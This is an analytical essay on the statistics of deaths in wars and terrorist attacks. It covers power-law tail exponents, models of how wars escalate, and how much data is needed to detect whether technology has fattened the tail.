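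Mohler (2013) found a similar bend in attacks with explosives, with the tail steepening above about 80 deaths. Accounting for the bend lowered the estimated chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York from 37% to 4%. However, only 43 attacks were above the bend, and the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.07). Mohler also calculated that, with an α of 2.4, the largest attack in a sample of 994 would have a 5% chance of killing about 12,000 people or more and a 1% chance of killing about 37,000 or more. It is hard to see how attackers with knives or guns could kill that many people.

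Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied in their *Rejoinder* that flexible curves can overfit when the threshold is high and few attacks remain. This is a fair point about 33 attacks, but even the 90% interval for ξ, from −0.45 to 0.25, excludes the 0.71 implied by an α of 2.4. They also argued that the power law should get some priority because only it had published mechanisms to explain it. That argument is weaker, because the planning model itself assumes a limit on severity, which would make the tail fall below a power law.

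Other comments questioned the assumptions behind every estimate. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran the method on simulated data in six set-ups, and in two of them the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time. Gill (2013) doubted that attacks by very different groups over 40 years come from one distribution, and pointed out that the data leave out cancelled and foiled attacks.

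### Change over time, and unconventional weapons

Comparing periods avoids some of the problems with comparing weapons, but the records also changed over time. Clauset and colleagues found that α was around 2 until 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards. The database began to include large numbers of domestic attacks at that point, so the increase in α doesn't show that the tail thinned.

*The Risk of Catastrophic Terrorism* (2009) reported the opposite trend. Mohtadi and Murshid took the deadliest day of terrorism in each half-year from 1968 to the start of 2006 and fitted an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The maxima grew by 6.8% a year on average, with a break in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution and the siege of the Grand Mosque in Mecca. In one of their models, ξ jumped from 0.01 to 1.40, which would mean a much fatter tail.

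But a rival model with the same number of parameters fitted better. In that model, ξ stayed constant and the scale more than doubled. Excluding the 11 September attacks weakened the evidence for a fatter tail, but the increase in scale remained. That increase does not show that individual attacks became deadlier, because the largest of many attacks tends to be larger than the largest of a few. By Newman's scaling rule, with an α of 2.38, ten times as many attacks would produce a largest attack about five times as big. Bogen and Jones found that the number of attacks with casualties rose over the period.

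Mohtadi and Murshid mention new weapons and tactics as possible causes but give more weight to intent. In their view, al-Qaeda differed from older groups in its greater appetite for violence, not in better access to technology.

They also compiled 450 chemical, biological and radiological incidents from 1950 to 2005. Too few of these incidents killed many people for a model of deaths, so they modelled casualties from 1977 onwards.

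| Casualties in one day | Yearly chance, chemical, biological or radiological | Yearly chance, conventional |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 28% | 56% |
| 5,000 or more | 11% | 10% |
| 10,000 or more | 8% | 3% |

The clearest sign in the terrorism data of a technology with a fatter tail is that unconventional weapons overtake conventional ones as the more common cause of disasters at around 5,000 casualties. But casualties include injuries, and the Tokyo attack shows how misleading injury counts can be. None of the 450 incidents killed people on a large scale. The record is even less informative about nuclear terrorism. Mohtadi and Murshid note that past frequencies would put its probability at zero, because it has never happened.

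### The record since 2007

In an earlier paper, *Analyzing Catastrophic Terrorist Events with Applications to the Food Industry* (2007), Mohtadi and Murshid expected that within ten years an attack would kill 1,000 people. In June 2014 Islamic State fighters killed well over 1,000 captured Iraqi cadets and soldiers from Camp Speicher, a base near Tikrit. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel.

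These attacks are a rough test of the dispute about the bend. Under Clauset and Woodard's power law, about one in 32 attacks with more than 100 deaths should kill at least 1,200. Under Reich and Porter's best fit above 100 deaths, about one in a million should, though at the top of their range for ξ it is about one in 200. Two attacks of roughly this size within ten years are therefore evidence against the thinnest tails.

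How strongly they count depends on what we treat as one attack. Schoenberg (2013), another of the commentators, warned that it can be very hard to say where one terrorist event ends and the next begins. The attackers on 7 October struck many towns, army bases and a music festival. The rule of one target, one city and one day would split this into dozens of entries, and the largest, the festival, would have fewer than 400 deaths. An attack of that size would be unremarkable even under Reich and Porter's thin tail. The Camp Speicher killings are easier to treat as one event, but some researchers would class the killing of prisoners as a war crime rather than terrorism.

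The Institute for Economics & Peace, a Sydney think tank, counted 5,582 deaths from 2,944 terrorist incidents in 2025, the lowest figures since 2007, according to PR Newswire's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Deaths in Western countries rose by 280%, but only to 57. ASIS International's *Terrorism Incidents and Deaths Dropped in 2025* adds that no large-scale global attack occurred that year, and that the war in Iran could reverse the decline.

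Fewer attacks make a very large one less likely even if α stays the same. But one quiet year is weak evidence that the tail has thinned, because a single attack as deadly as the one on New York would have raised the 2025 death total by about half. The large attacks of 2014 and 2023 also don't suggest that new weapons cause extreme death tolls, since the killers in both relied mainly on firearms.

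## Why do a few wars grow so large, and where could technology enter?

The planning model of terrorism produced a power law by combining exponential growth with a constant chance of failure. The same reasoning applies to a war in progress. It also lets us distinguish technologies that would fatten the tail from those that would only make every war deadlier.

### Growth against stopping

Suppose that a war's death toll starts at x_0 and grows at a constant rate g. Suppose also that the war has a constant hazard h of ending, which means that it is equally likely to end next month whether it began last year or ten years ago. With h in place of the plotters' failure rate, the chance that the war reaches size x is

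P(x) = (x / x_0)^(−h/g)

The survival exponent is h/g, and α is 1 + h/g. The distribution is a power law because every tenfold increase in deaths takes the same length of time, and the same fraction of the remaining wars ends during that time. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces the derivation to Willis and Yule, who applied it to the geographical distribution of plants and animals in 1922.

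Clauset's survival exponent of 0.53 for interstate wars would mean that deaths grow at nearly twice the rate at which wars stop. Interstate wars since 1946 have lasted 2.1 years on average, so they stop at a rate of about 0.48 a year. Deaths would then grow at a continuous rate of about 0.90 a year, which multiplies the toll by 2.5 every year.

A weapon that doubles the deaths at every stage of every war doubles x_0 but does not change h/g, so it changes only the scale. Technology lowers α only if it makes death tolls grow faster relative to the rate at which wars end. If death tolls tripled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, and wars lasted as long as before, α would fall from 1.53 to about 1.43. In the earlier worked example, that change more than doubled the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War. Lengthening the average war from 2.1 to 2.6 years would have the same effect.

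Faster killing does not fatten the tail if wars end proportionally sooner. Suppose a new weapon doubles the growth rate g, but armies collapse or governments give in twice as quickly, so h also doubles. Wars of each size are then as common as before, but shorter.

### When growth is random

Real wars don't grow smoothly. Beare and Toda (2017), in *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, proved a more general result that allows growth to vary. Let p be the chance that a war ends in a given year, and let G be the random factor by which its yearly deaths change if it continues. The survival exponent is the positive number ζ that solves

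(1 − p) · E[G^ζ] = 1

where E means the average over all possible values of G. Suppose that wars have a 20% chance of ending each year, and that otherwise deaths either double or halve, with equal probability. Then ζ is 1, because the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. That gives an α of 2. If deaths instead triple or fall to a third, α drops to 1.63.

In both cases the rises and falls cancel out, so the typical war doesn't grow. But a few wars happen to escalate several years in a row, and the bigger swings in the second case make those wars larger, which fattens the tail. Technology could therefore fatten the tail by making the intensity of fighting more volatile, even if it made sharp falls as likely as sharp rises.

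The result requires a war's growth rate to be independent of its current size, a property economists call Gibrat's law, and of when the war ends. The chance of a very long war must fall exponentially with its length, and enormous one-year jumps in size must be rare enough for the equation to have a solution. Wars can start at different sizes, which affects only the scale, as long as the starting sizes have a thinner tail than the final ones. If every war lasted the same number of years, the sizes would be roughly lognormal instead.

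Growth in one year can depend on growth in the year before, and this changes the exponent. When Beare and Toda modelled the populations of Japanese municipalities as if growth were independent from one period to the next, they got a survival exponent of 8 to 9, while the actual populations gave about 1.3. A model in which growth persisted between periods came close to the real figure. By the same logic, wars in which one escalation tends to follow another would have a fatter tail than if their yearly changes were independent.

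The early spread of COVID-19 in the United States was a rare case in which researchers could measure both growth and duration well enough to check the mechanism. Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19 cases*, used daily counts from 2,121 counties up to the end of March 2020. Cases grew by about 18% a day, regardless of how many a county already had. From the growth rates and the time since each county's first case, they calculated a survival exponent of 0.936. Estimating the exponent directly from the case counts gave 0.930, with a standard error of 0.081, so a match that close was partly luck. The mechanism works only early in an epidemic, because growth slows as fewer people are left to infect.

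The condition about stopping is the most doubtful one for wars. Cioffi-Revilla (1989), in *Mathematical Contributions to the Scientific Understanding of War*, describes war dilation, in which wars become less likely to end once they have begun. In the post-war civil wars that Clauset and colleagues studied for *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, the hazard of ending fell from about 0.57 a year in the first four years to 0.09 afterwards. A falling hazard fattens the tail, because the wars that have had time to grow large are the least likely to stop. A smooth curve in which the hazard keeps falling fit the durations about as well. If that curve is right, very long wars are too common for the equation to apply.

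### How wars escalated after 1946

A war can grow large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. To find out which matters most, Clauset and colleagues used PRIO's data on yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Their study, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, covers 1,714 years of fighting in civil wars but only 119 in interstate wars.

The duration of wars explains only part of the variation in how many people they kill. Ethiopia's war with the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in its last four years. Duration accounts for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of battle deaths across interstate wars and about 30% across civil wars.

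Clauset and colleagues calculated an escalation factor for each pair of consecutive years in a war by dividing the second year's deaths by the first year's. Yearly deaths in Guatemala's civil war, for example, were around 2,000 for most of three decades, but rose to 10,000 in the early 1980s and then fell back.

The 1,415 factors from civil wars were roughly symmetric, so large rises were about as common as equally large falls. Rises and falls both had power-law tails with an exponent of 2.1 ± 0.1. In each further year of a war, deaths had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and about a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold.

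In theory, factors like these are enough to give wars a heavy tail. A single extreme jump can turn a small war into a huge one, so if jumps can be any size, the tail for whole wars must be at least as fat as the tail for jumps. That would put α for wars at 2.1 or below, even if no war escalated twice.

Large civil wars depart from this pattern. Once a civil war was killing more than about 500 people a year, its deaths tended to fall the next year, and the tendency grew stronger as the toll rose. Large interstate wars were as likely to escalate as to de-escalate. Clauset and colleagues suggest that states can keep escalating because they can tax, conscript and draw in allies, whereas rebels have fewer resources and a civil war draws on one country's population. Foreign support may loosen these limits. The researchers give the example of Afghanistan, where the United States armed the rebels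 and just under a million people died in battle between 1979 and 1992.

The interstate evidence for this contrast is thin, with 97 yearly changes from 18 wars, none on the scale of the world wars. Some of the apparent de-escalation in civil wars could also come from data errors, since a year with an overstated toll will usually be followed by a year with a lower one.

### Simulating civil and interstate wars

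Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars to test whether escalation could explain their sizes. For each simulated war, they drew a duration and a first-year death toll from the historical record. They then multiplied each year's deaths by an escalation factor drawn from real wars of similar intensity. The simulated wars closely matched the real distribution of sizes. When they left out escalation and multiplied the first year's deaths by the duration, they got too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

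They had too little yearly data to do the same for interstate wars, so they adapted the civil-war model and compared its output with the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003.

| Model | First-year deaths | Escalation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total deaths in a one-year interstate war | None | Far too few large wars |
| 2 | First-year deaths in a civil war, times 20 | One factor per year | Somewhat too few of the very largest wars |
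| 3 | Same as Model 2 | Faster | Closest match of the three |

All three models used durations from interstate wars. Models 2 and 3 used escalation factors from civil wars but removed the tendency of large wars to de-escalate. The paper's main text describes Model 3 as drawing two factors for each year, while the appendix describes it as squaring a single factor.

In the equation for random growth, faster escalation helps because squaring every factor halves the survival exponent, whatever the distribution of the factors. With the fitted distribution and a 48% chance each year that a war ends, the equation gives an α of about 1.9 for Model 2. For Model 3, it gives about 1.7 with two separate factors and 1.4 with a squared one. The historical value of 1.53 lies between the two Model 3 values, while Model 2's tail is clearly too thin.

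But this does not show that interstate wars really escalate faster than civil wars. PRIO often spreads a war's total evenly over its years, which creates artificial pauses in escalation that Model 2 reproduces. In the appendix, Clauset and colleagues replaced the recorded factors with a smooth curve without the excess of unchanged years. That version used one factor per year and matched the record about as well as Model 3. The extra speed in Model 3 may therefore only make up for a flaw in the data.

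Another version gave interstate wars the longer durations of civil wars. The simulated wars were too large, but Clauset and colleagues saw no change in the shape of the tail. The equation predicts that longer wars lower α, though only by about 0.2 in this case, which would be hard to see in a graph of 50 simulations.

The models show that escalation can produce a tail like the real one. They are weaker evidence that escalation did produce the real one, because the researchers chose the multiplier of 20 and the speed of escalation with the historical record in mind.

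### Chain reactions between states

Growth models treat a war as a single quantity and leave out how it spreads. Cederman built a simulation in which new technology sets off wars, and wars grow by drawing in more states. It borrows the idea of self-organized criticality from the physics of sandpiles. As grains fall onto a pile, stress builds up until one more grain causes a slide, and the sizes of the slides follow a power law.

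The simulation begins with 900 small states on a square grid. Each state divides its resources among its borders, sends more to active fronts, and attacks a neighbour when it has roughly 2.2 times the neighbour's strength at their shared border. The winner absorbs and taxes the territory it conquers, although distant provinces yield less. In one example, 66 states remained after 500 rounds, and few had any reason to attack.

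Cederman then introduced an innovation that favours attackers. A state that adopts it needs a smaller advantage before it attacks, and its attacks succeed more often. Each state has a one in 1,000 chance of adopting it in each round. Most adoptions lead to nothing or to a local war. Occasionally, a conquest changes the balance of power for the neighbours, who attack in turn, and the war spreads across much of the grid.

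A bigger innovation made the tail fatter. When it lowered the threshold for attack by 5%, the survival exponent was 0.75, equivalent to an α of 1.75. When it lowered the threshold by 15%, the survival exponent was 0.41, the same as Cederman's estimate for real interstate wars. Each result combines 30 runs from the same starting map. In the published version, *Modeling the Size of Wars* (Cederman 2003), the power law also depends on technological change.

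Several limitations make the simulation's match with real wars less impressive. It measures a war by how many pairs of states fight and for how long, not by deaths. Cederman had to tune it carefully so that it would "simmer" without boiling over, and acknowledged that it probably produces power laws over too narrow a range of settings. The simulation also has no alliances, and its states never develop better defences. Cederman notes that real defenders tend to catch up, so the attackers' advantage may be temporary. An offensive innovation might therefore fatten the tail for only a few decades.

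### Armed groups that merge and scatter

Another family of models concerns single attacks and battles within a war. In *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism* (2005), Johnson, Spagat and colleagues proposed that an insurgent force is always merging into larger units and breaking up into smaller ones. Each unit has an attack strength, the number of casualties it typically causes in one event.

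At each step, the model picks a unit at random, with stronger units more likely to be picked. With a small probability ν, the unit shatters into pieces of strength 1, as fighters might scatter when an army approaches. Otherwise it merges with another unit picked in the same way. The numbers of new and disappearing units of each strength eventually balance, and the number of units of strength s is then proportional to

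s^(−2.5) · [4(1 − ν)/(2 − ν)²]^s

If every unit is equally likely to be involved in an event, casualties per event follow the same distribution, with an α of 2.5. The term in brackets is slightly below 1, so it eventually makes the tail fall faster than a power law. This happens at a strength of about 40,000 with one break-up in every 100 steps, and at about 360 with one in every ten. Rarer break-ups therefore extend the power law to larger events without changing its exponent.

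The exponent α changes only if large units become more or less stable than small ones. If the chance that a unit merges or breaks up falls with its strength s as s^(−δ), α becomes 2.5 − δ. Johnson and colleagues used this to interpret two wars. In Colombia, α fell from about 3.5 in the early 1990s towards 2.5 over 15 years, which they attribute to better infrastructure and communications that let guerrillas gather in larger units. In Iraq, α was about 1.8 during the 2003 invasion, when a conventional army was fighting, and rose as the insurgents split into smaller groups.

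This is the most direct claim in any of these models that a technology fattened a tail, but Johnson and colleagues did not measure communications or test other explanations. They also partly projected the common value of 2.5. Their estimates over the whole period were about 3 for Colombia and 2 for Iraq, and they extended trend lines to argue that the two would meet.

The theory has since become hard to refute because almost any conflict would fit it. Spagat and colleagues say that its validity does not depend on the exponent being 2.5, and *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* allows any value from 1.5 to 3.5, with the value determined by how stable the large groups are.

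That 2026 study followed α over time, using records of individual events from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED).

| Conflict and period | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen, February 2023 to January 2025 | 3.27 | 3.00 to 3.53 |
| Yemen, January to April 2025 | 2.93 | 2.74 to 3.10 |
| Yemen, April to July 2025 | 2.48 | 2.28 to 2.66 |
| Yemen, after mid-July 2025 | 3.50 | 3.17 to 3.82 |
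| Syria, September to November 2024 | 2.91 | 2.57 to 3.25 |
| Syria, November 2024 to March 2025 | 2.89 | 2.54 to 3.22 |
| Syria, March to July 2025 | 2.59 | 2.29 to 2.88 |
| Syria, after mid-July 2025 | 3.50 | 3.06 to 3.92 |

If the theory is right, fighters in both countries gathered into larger, more stable groups in the first half of 2025 and then scattered. The researchers tentatively suggest that a falling α could be a warning sign of escalation.

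The data are too poor to support much of this. ACLED used to record ten deaths when it did not know the toll, and Spagat and colleagues had already shown a large artificial spike at ten in its figures for Yemen. For the last Yemen period, the fitted curve differs from the data by as much as 65 percentage points. Several of the deadliest events also had little to do with how local fighters were organised. They include an explosion at a petrol station in Yemen and air strikes by the United States and Israel.

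### From single events to whole wars

Individual events within wars have an α of about 2.5, but whole wars have an α of 1.5 to 1.7. Adding up events would not lower the exponent if every war had the same number of them, all drawn from one power law with an α of 2.5, so the whole-war tail is fatter because wars differ from one another.

Spagat and colleagues showed this by simulating 1,000 wars. Each war had its own event exponent, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The number of events per war followed a lognormal distribution. They added up the deaths in each war, took samples of 100 wars and fitted power laws to the totals. Most of the fitted exponents were between 1.5 and 1.7, with p-values around 0.5, much like those for real wars.

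The largest simulated wars combined many events with an unusually fat tail. In a war of 1,000 events where the smallest possible event kills one person, an event exponent of 2.5 gives an average of three deaths per event, or about 3,000 in total. With an exponent of 1.5, the largest event alone would kill around a million people by Newman's scaling rule and account for most of the deaths.

The simulation shows that the two sets of exponents are compatible, but it doesn't identify what makes real wars large. No attack or battle in the Colombian or Iraqi data comes near a million deaths. Wars may reach such totals through many more events rather than a few gigantic ones, as they would if fighting escalated from year to year. Either way, a technology that made the number of events vary more from war to war could fatten the tail for whole wars while leaving the typical event exponent at 2.5.

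### Which parameters could technology change?

The technologies in this table are examples of what could move each parameter, not findings about what has.

| Model | Parameter | Technology that could change it | Effect on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and stopping | Growth rate, g | Faster mobilisation and arms production raise it | Lower α |
| Growth and stopping | Stopping hazard, h | Weapons that settle wars quickly raise it | Higher α |
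| Growth and stopping | Starting size, x_0 | Weapons that kill more at every stage raise it | Larger scale, same α |
| Yearly escalation | Spread of escalation factors | Weapons that states can hold back and then use suddenly widen it | Lower α |
| Yearly escalation | De-escalation of large civil wars | Arms supplies from abroad weaken it | Fatter tail for civil wars |
| Cederman's model | Advantage to attackers | Offensive innovations raise it, and defensive ones lower it | Lower α when attackers gain |
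| Merging and scattering | Stability of large groups | Better communications raise it, and surveillance from the air lowers it | Lower α when large groups are more stable |
| Merging and scattering | Break-up rate, ν | Concealment lowers it | Same α, but the power law extends to larger events |

Many technologies would change more than one parameter. Radios help guerrillas gather, but they also help armies find them. Railways can bring reinforcements to a front for years, which keeps a war growing, or deliver an army quickly enough to end the war in weeks. With nuclear weapons, a war could go from thousands of deaths to millions in a day, which would raise g enormously. But fear of that outcome could lead governments to end wars sooner, which would raise h. Predicting the net effect on α from the growth model would require measurements of both g and h.

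## How can a change in the tail exponent be detected, and how much data does it take?

Nobody has measured g and h well enough to predict technology's effect on α, so the alternative is to test the war record for a change in α. Statisticians have developed several such tests, mostly for finance, where one stock market supplies thousands of daily returns. The interstate war record has only 51 wars above Clauset's threshold.

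### Comparing two periods

The simplest test splits the record at a date chosen in advance, estimates α on each side, and checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. The date has to come from outside the death tolls, such as the first use of nuclear weapons. Since each estimate has a standard error of roughly (α − 1)/√n, the difference between periods with n₁ and n₂ wars has a standard error of

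(α − 1) · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A difference of at least 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level.

A likelihood-ratio test does the same job in a form that also works when the date is unknown. It compares how probable the data are when each period has its own exponent with how probable they are under one shared exponent. For power laws above a fixed threshold, the score is

LR = 2 · [n₁ ln(α₁ − 1) + n₂ ln(α₂ − 1) − (n₁ + n₂) ln(α₀ − 1)]

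where α₁ and α₂ are the estimates for the two periods and α₀ is the estimate for all the wars together. If α never changed, the score exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of records.

Suppose the first 25 large wars gave an α of 1.63 and the next 26 gave 1.43. In the earlier worked example, a fall half that size more than doubled the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War. But the score here would be only 1.8, so the test would not reject a constant exponent.

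### How many wars it takes

A common standard for planning a test is 80% power at the 5% level. The test then catches a real change of the chosen size four times out of five, and raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. To meet that standard, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84 so that most samples clear the bar. If both periods have n wars and α shifts by δ, then

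n = 2 · (2.80 · (α − 1) / δ)²

Detecting a shift of 0.1 in a tail exponent around 1.53 takes 2 × (2.80 × 0.53 / 0.1)², or about 440 wars in each period. In 181 years, 51 wars above the threshold began, or 0.28 a year, so each period would have to last more than 1,500 years. Detecting a shift of 0.2 would take a quarter as many wars.

| Shift in α | Wars per period | Years per period | Years per period if the date is unknown |
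|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 441 | 1,565 | about 2,900 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 391 | about 700 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 174 | about 320 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 98 | about 180 |

If we split the existing record in half, we could therefore reliably detect only a shift of about 0.4 or more. Testing only for a fatter tail, not a thinner one, lowers the requirement for a shift of 0.1 to about 350 wars, or 1,230 years. These figures also assume that wars are independent. If one large war makes another more likely, as the First World War arguably did, each war adds less information and the periods would have to be longer.

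Splitting the wars at 1945 makes a shift harder to detect than splitting them evenly. In the appendix to *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel count only 17 interstate wars above their threshold since the Second World War. With 17 wars after the split and 34 before it, a real shift of 0.1 in α would produce a significant result about 10% of the time. A test at the 5% level produces a significant result 5% of the time even when α has not changed, so a null result would be almost no evidence about whether α shifted by 0.1.

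With so few wars, the two estimates of the tail exponent must differ by about 0.3 to be statistically significant. If the true shift were 0.1, any significant estimate of the shift would exaggerate it at least threefold.

Longer lists of wars help only somewhat. Project Mars lists 252 wars, but even if all of them followed one power law with an α of 1.53, comparing the two halves of the list would have 80% power to detect only shifts in α of about 0.19 or more.

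Terrorism data are more promising. The number of events needed grows with the square of the survival exponent, so at an α of 2.4, detecting a shift of 0.1 requires about 3,100 attacks per period, far more than the number of wars. But in 2007 there were about 2,000 deadly attacks, and roughly 7.5% of them killed ten or more people. At that rate, 3,100 attacks of that size would occur in about 20 years.

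### Fifty wars from a thinner tail

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used a simulation to show how easily researchers could miss a large change. They drew 200 samples of 50 wars from power laws with exponents between 1.5 and 1.9, all starting at 1,000 deaths, and estimated the exponent for each sample. When the true exponent was 1.7, the estimate fell below 1.6 in 15% of the samples. Most researchers would take such an estimate to agree with Clauset's 1.53, whose 95% interval runs from 1.37 to 1.76.

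Yet in the simulation's set-up, wars with more than a million deaths are four times as common at an exponent of 1.5 as at 1.7. Using Clauset's threshold and onset rate, we would expect about 2.0 wars per century with more than a million battle deaths if α is 1.53, and 0.9 if it is 1.7. A formal comparison of two periods with about 50 large wars each would detect that change less than 30% of the time.

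A real sample may also contain fewer than fifty wars. With 17 wars and a true exponent of 1.7, about 23% of samples would give an estimate below 1.6. Spagat and his co-authors were criticising the argument that, because one power law fits both the whole record and the years since 1945, war has not changed. Their simulation is a strong objection to that argument. It is equally a reason for caution about claims that α did change, because estimates from such small samples vary widely by chance.

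### When the date is unknown

Researchers often don't know when a change would have happened, because new weapons spread over decades and their effects may come late. One solution is to calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic for every possible date and take the highest. But the highest of many statistics tends to be large even when nothing has changed, so the critical value has to be higher than it would be for a single known date.

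A test that searches the record for the best date for a change needs a higher critical value than a test of a date chosen in advance. For one parameter, the 5% critical value for a date chosen in advance is 3.84. A corrected table in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives 8.68 when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record, and 9.71 when it leaves out only the first and last 5%. A researcher who searched for the best date but used 3.84 would find a false change well over 10% of the time.

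The higher threshold requires more data. For a change halfway through the record, a score of 8.68 corresponds to 2.95 standard errors instead of 1.96, so detecting a shift of 0.1 with 80% power takes up to about 800 wars per period. The last column of the table uses this threshold. The figures there slightly overstate the number of wars needed, because the score at a date near the true one sometimes exceeds the threshold when the score at the true date does not.

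An exponent estimated from three or four wars is nearly meaningless, so the search for a change has to leave out the ends of the record. In Clauset's record, this excludes any change within the last seven or eight large wars, which take about 27 years to accumulate. The effects of the newest technology are therefore the hardest to detect.

Critical values from large-sample theory can also be too lenient for short records. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives an example from a model of American economic growth with about 50 years of quarterly data. The highest score, 27, had a p-value of 0.008 under the theory but 0.106 when Hansen simulated the test on artificial data with no change. One method dated the supposed break to between 1979 and 1982, and another to anywhere from 1981 to 2011. A change in war dated that loosely would be hard to attribute to a particular weapon.

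### Tests built on the Hill estimator

Financial economists usually estimate tail exponents with the Hill estimator, which uses the same formula as maximum likelihood. The researcher chooses how many of the largest observations to keep, and the smallest of these sets the threshold. Quintos, Fan and Phillips (2001), in *Structural Change Tests in Tail Behaviour and the Asian Crisis*, used the estimator to build three tests for a change in the exponent at an unknown date.

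The recursive test starts with the early part of the record, adds one observation at a time, and compares each new estimate of the tail exponent with the estimate for the full record. The rolling test uses a window of fixed length that moves through the record. The sequential test compares the data before each possible date of change with the data after it.

The recursive test can detect a tail that grows fatter, but not one that grows thinner. If the tail grows fatter, new extreme events enter the set of largest observations and lower the estimated exponent, but if it grows thinner, the old extremes stay in that set and keep the estimate low. In a war record that starts in 1823, the two world wars would remain among the largest events however mild later wars were, so the test would be poorly suited to finding a thinner tail after 1945.

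Quintos and colleagues measured the power of the tests on simulated series of 500 observations that mimic financial returns. The survival exponent changed by a factor of two halfway through each series. They treated the largest tenth of the observations as the tail, which gave them about 50, close to the number of large interstate wars.

| Test | Survival exponent falls from 4 to 2 (fatter tail) | Survival exponent rises from 2 to 4 (thinner tail) |
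|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 53% | 9% |
| Rolling | 36% | 36% |
| Sequential | 0% | 0% |

For wars, a change of that proportion would lower α from 1.53 to about 1.27, which means a fatter tail, or raise it to 2.06. The best of the three tests would detect the fatter tail only about half the time.

The same researchers applied the tests to about 930 daily returns from each of three stock markets around the Asian financial crisis of 1997. They split the data at July 1997, when the three countries loosened their currency pegs, and found that the tail was significantly fatter afterward in Malaysia and Indonesia but not in Thailand. In Indonesia the survival exponent fell from 2.80 to 2.05. The recursive and rolling tests, which did not use that date, also detected significant changes in Malaysia and Indonesia and placed them in August 1997. The sequential test detected a significant change only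 in Malaysia, probably because it has little power in short series.

All of these tests depend on the Hill estimator. *Change Point Tests for the Tail Index of β-Mixing Random Variables* (Hoga, 2016) extends them to a wide class of other estimators and proves that, in large samples, the critical values are the same for all of them. Researchers can therefore check whether an apparent change shows up with only one estimator, though this doesn't add information to a short record.

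### Exponents that drift

Technology might change α gradually, in which case there is no single date to find. Estimates of α from a moving window can be plotted to look for a gradual change, but the plot can show a long rise or fall even when α is constant, because neighbouring windows share most of their data and their estimates move together.

Tail estimates from a moving window can vary widely even without significant evidence that the tail has changed. Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, estimated the shape parameter ξ for daily losses on the S&P 500 index of American shares from 1990 to 2026. An ordinary moving window of 500 trading days gave values from 0.24 to 0.78. Their own method, which weights nearby days more heavily and uses one threshold for each window, gave values from 0.22 to 0.42, and this variation was not significant (p = 0.22).

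Adjusting each day's loss for the market's volatility at the time made the variation in ξ significant (p = 0.02 or less). So even with 9,179 days of data, whether the variation is significant depends on what the researcher adjusts for.

The claim that the tail grew fatter in Colombia's guerrilla war relied on estimates from moving windows. One of the plots by Johnson and colleagues uses two-year windows that advance by one year, so each estimate shares half its period with the next. A fall in α from 3.5 to 2.5 may well be large enough to be real, but its smoothness is weak evidence for a steady trend.

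Li and Peng recommend that each window contain the equivalent of 20 to 40 tail observations, which for interstate wars means about 70 to 140 years. A 181-year record fits only one or two non-overlapping windows of that length, so a plot of α over time would add little to a comparison of two periods.

### Testing against a measure of technology

A researcher could test directly whether α varies with technology, rather than whether it changed over time. Technology would be a covariate, a characteristic recorded for each war alongside its death toll. For example, the researcher could compare wars between industrialised states with other wars in the same decades.

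Yang (2026), in *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance—Covariate Independence*, proposes a test that suits this question. Let w be a high threshold and x the value of the covariate. For a war with more than w deaths, the chance that its toll is more than r times w is approximately

r^(−(α(x) − 1))

If α is the same at every level of technology, this chance doesn't depend on x. That holds even if technology makes large wars more frequent or multiplies every death toll, because those effects cancel out when we look only at wars above the threshold and measure each relative to it. So the question is whether the relative sizes of the large wars are statistically independent of technology.

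To run the test, a researcher keeps the wars above the threshold and takes the logarithm of each toll divided by the threshold. The researcher then calculates the distance covariance between these logarithms and the covariate. This measure picks up curved relationships as well as straight ones, so the researcher doesn't have to specify in advance how technology affects α. The next step is to shuffle the logarithms among the wars many times and recalculate the distance covariance after each shuffle. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the wars share a common exponent.

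Yang tried the method on 24,944 French motor insurance claims. The largest claims were bigger for drivers with worse claims records, but the test gave no evidence that the tail of their claims was fatter (p = 0.72 and 0.73 at two thresholds). The same pattern in war would mean that technology had raised the scale and left α unchanged.

If one group has a fatter tail, it supplies most of the events above a high threshold, leaving few from the other group for comparison. To avoid this, Yang uses a fifth of the data to learn which division into two groups is likely to be informative, then divides the data that way and keeps the largest events from each group.

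Neither version of the test works well on small samples. In one of Yang's simulations, with 50 tail observations, the survival exponent varied with the covariate from about 1.5 to 2.5. The basic test detected this in 14% of samples and the two-group version in 16%. When the exponent varied from about 1 to 3, the rates were 34% and 53%. For wars, the survival exponent (α − 1) would vary by about the same proportion if α ranged from 1.27 to 1.79. The two-group version also had 2,000 observations to draw on, whereas Clauset's list has 95 wars in total.

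No published study appears to apply this test, or a similar one, to war deaths with a measure of technology as the covariate. Sample size is one obstacle, and choosing the measure is another. Anything that has risen steadily since 1823, such as explosive power or energy use, rose together with world population, the number of states and the quality of records, so a test against it can't separate technology from those other trends.

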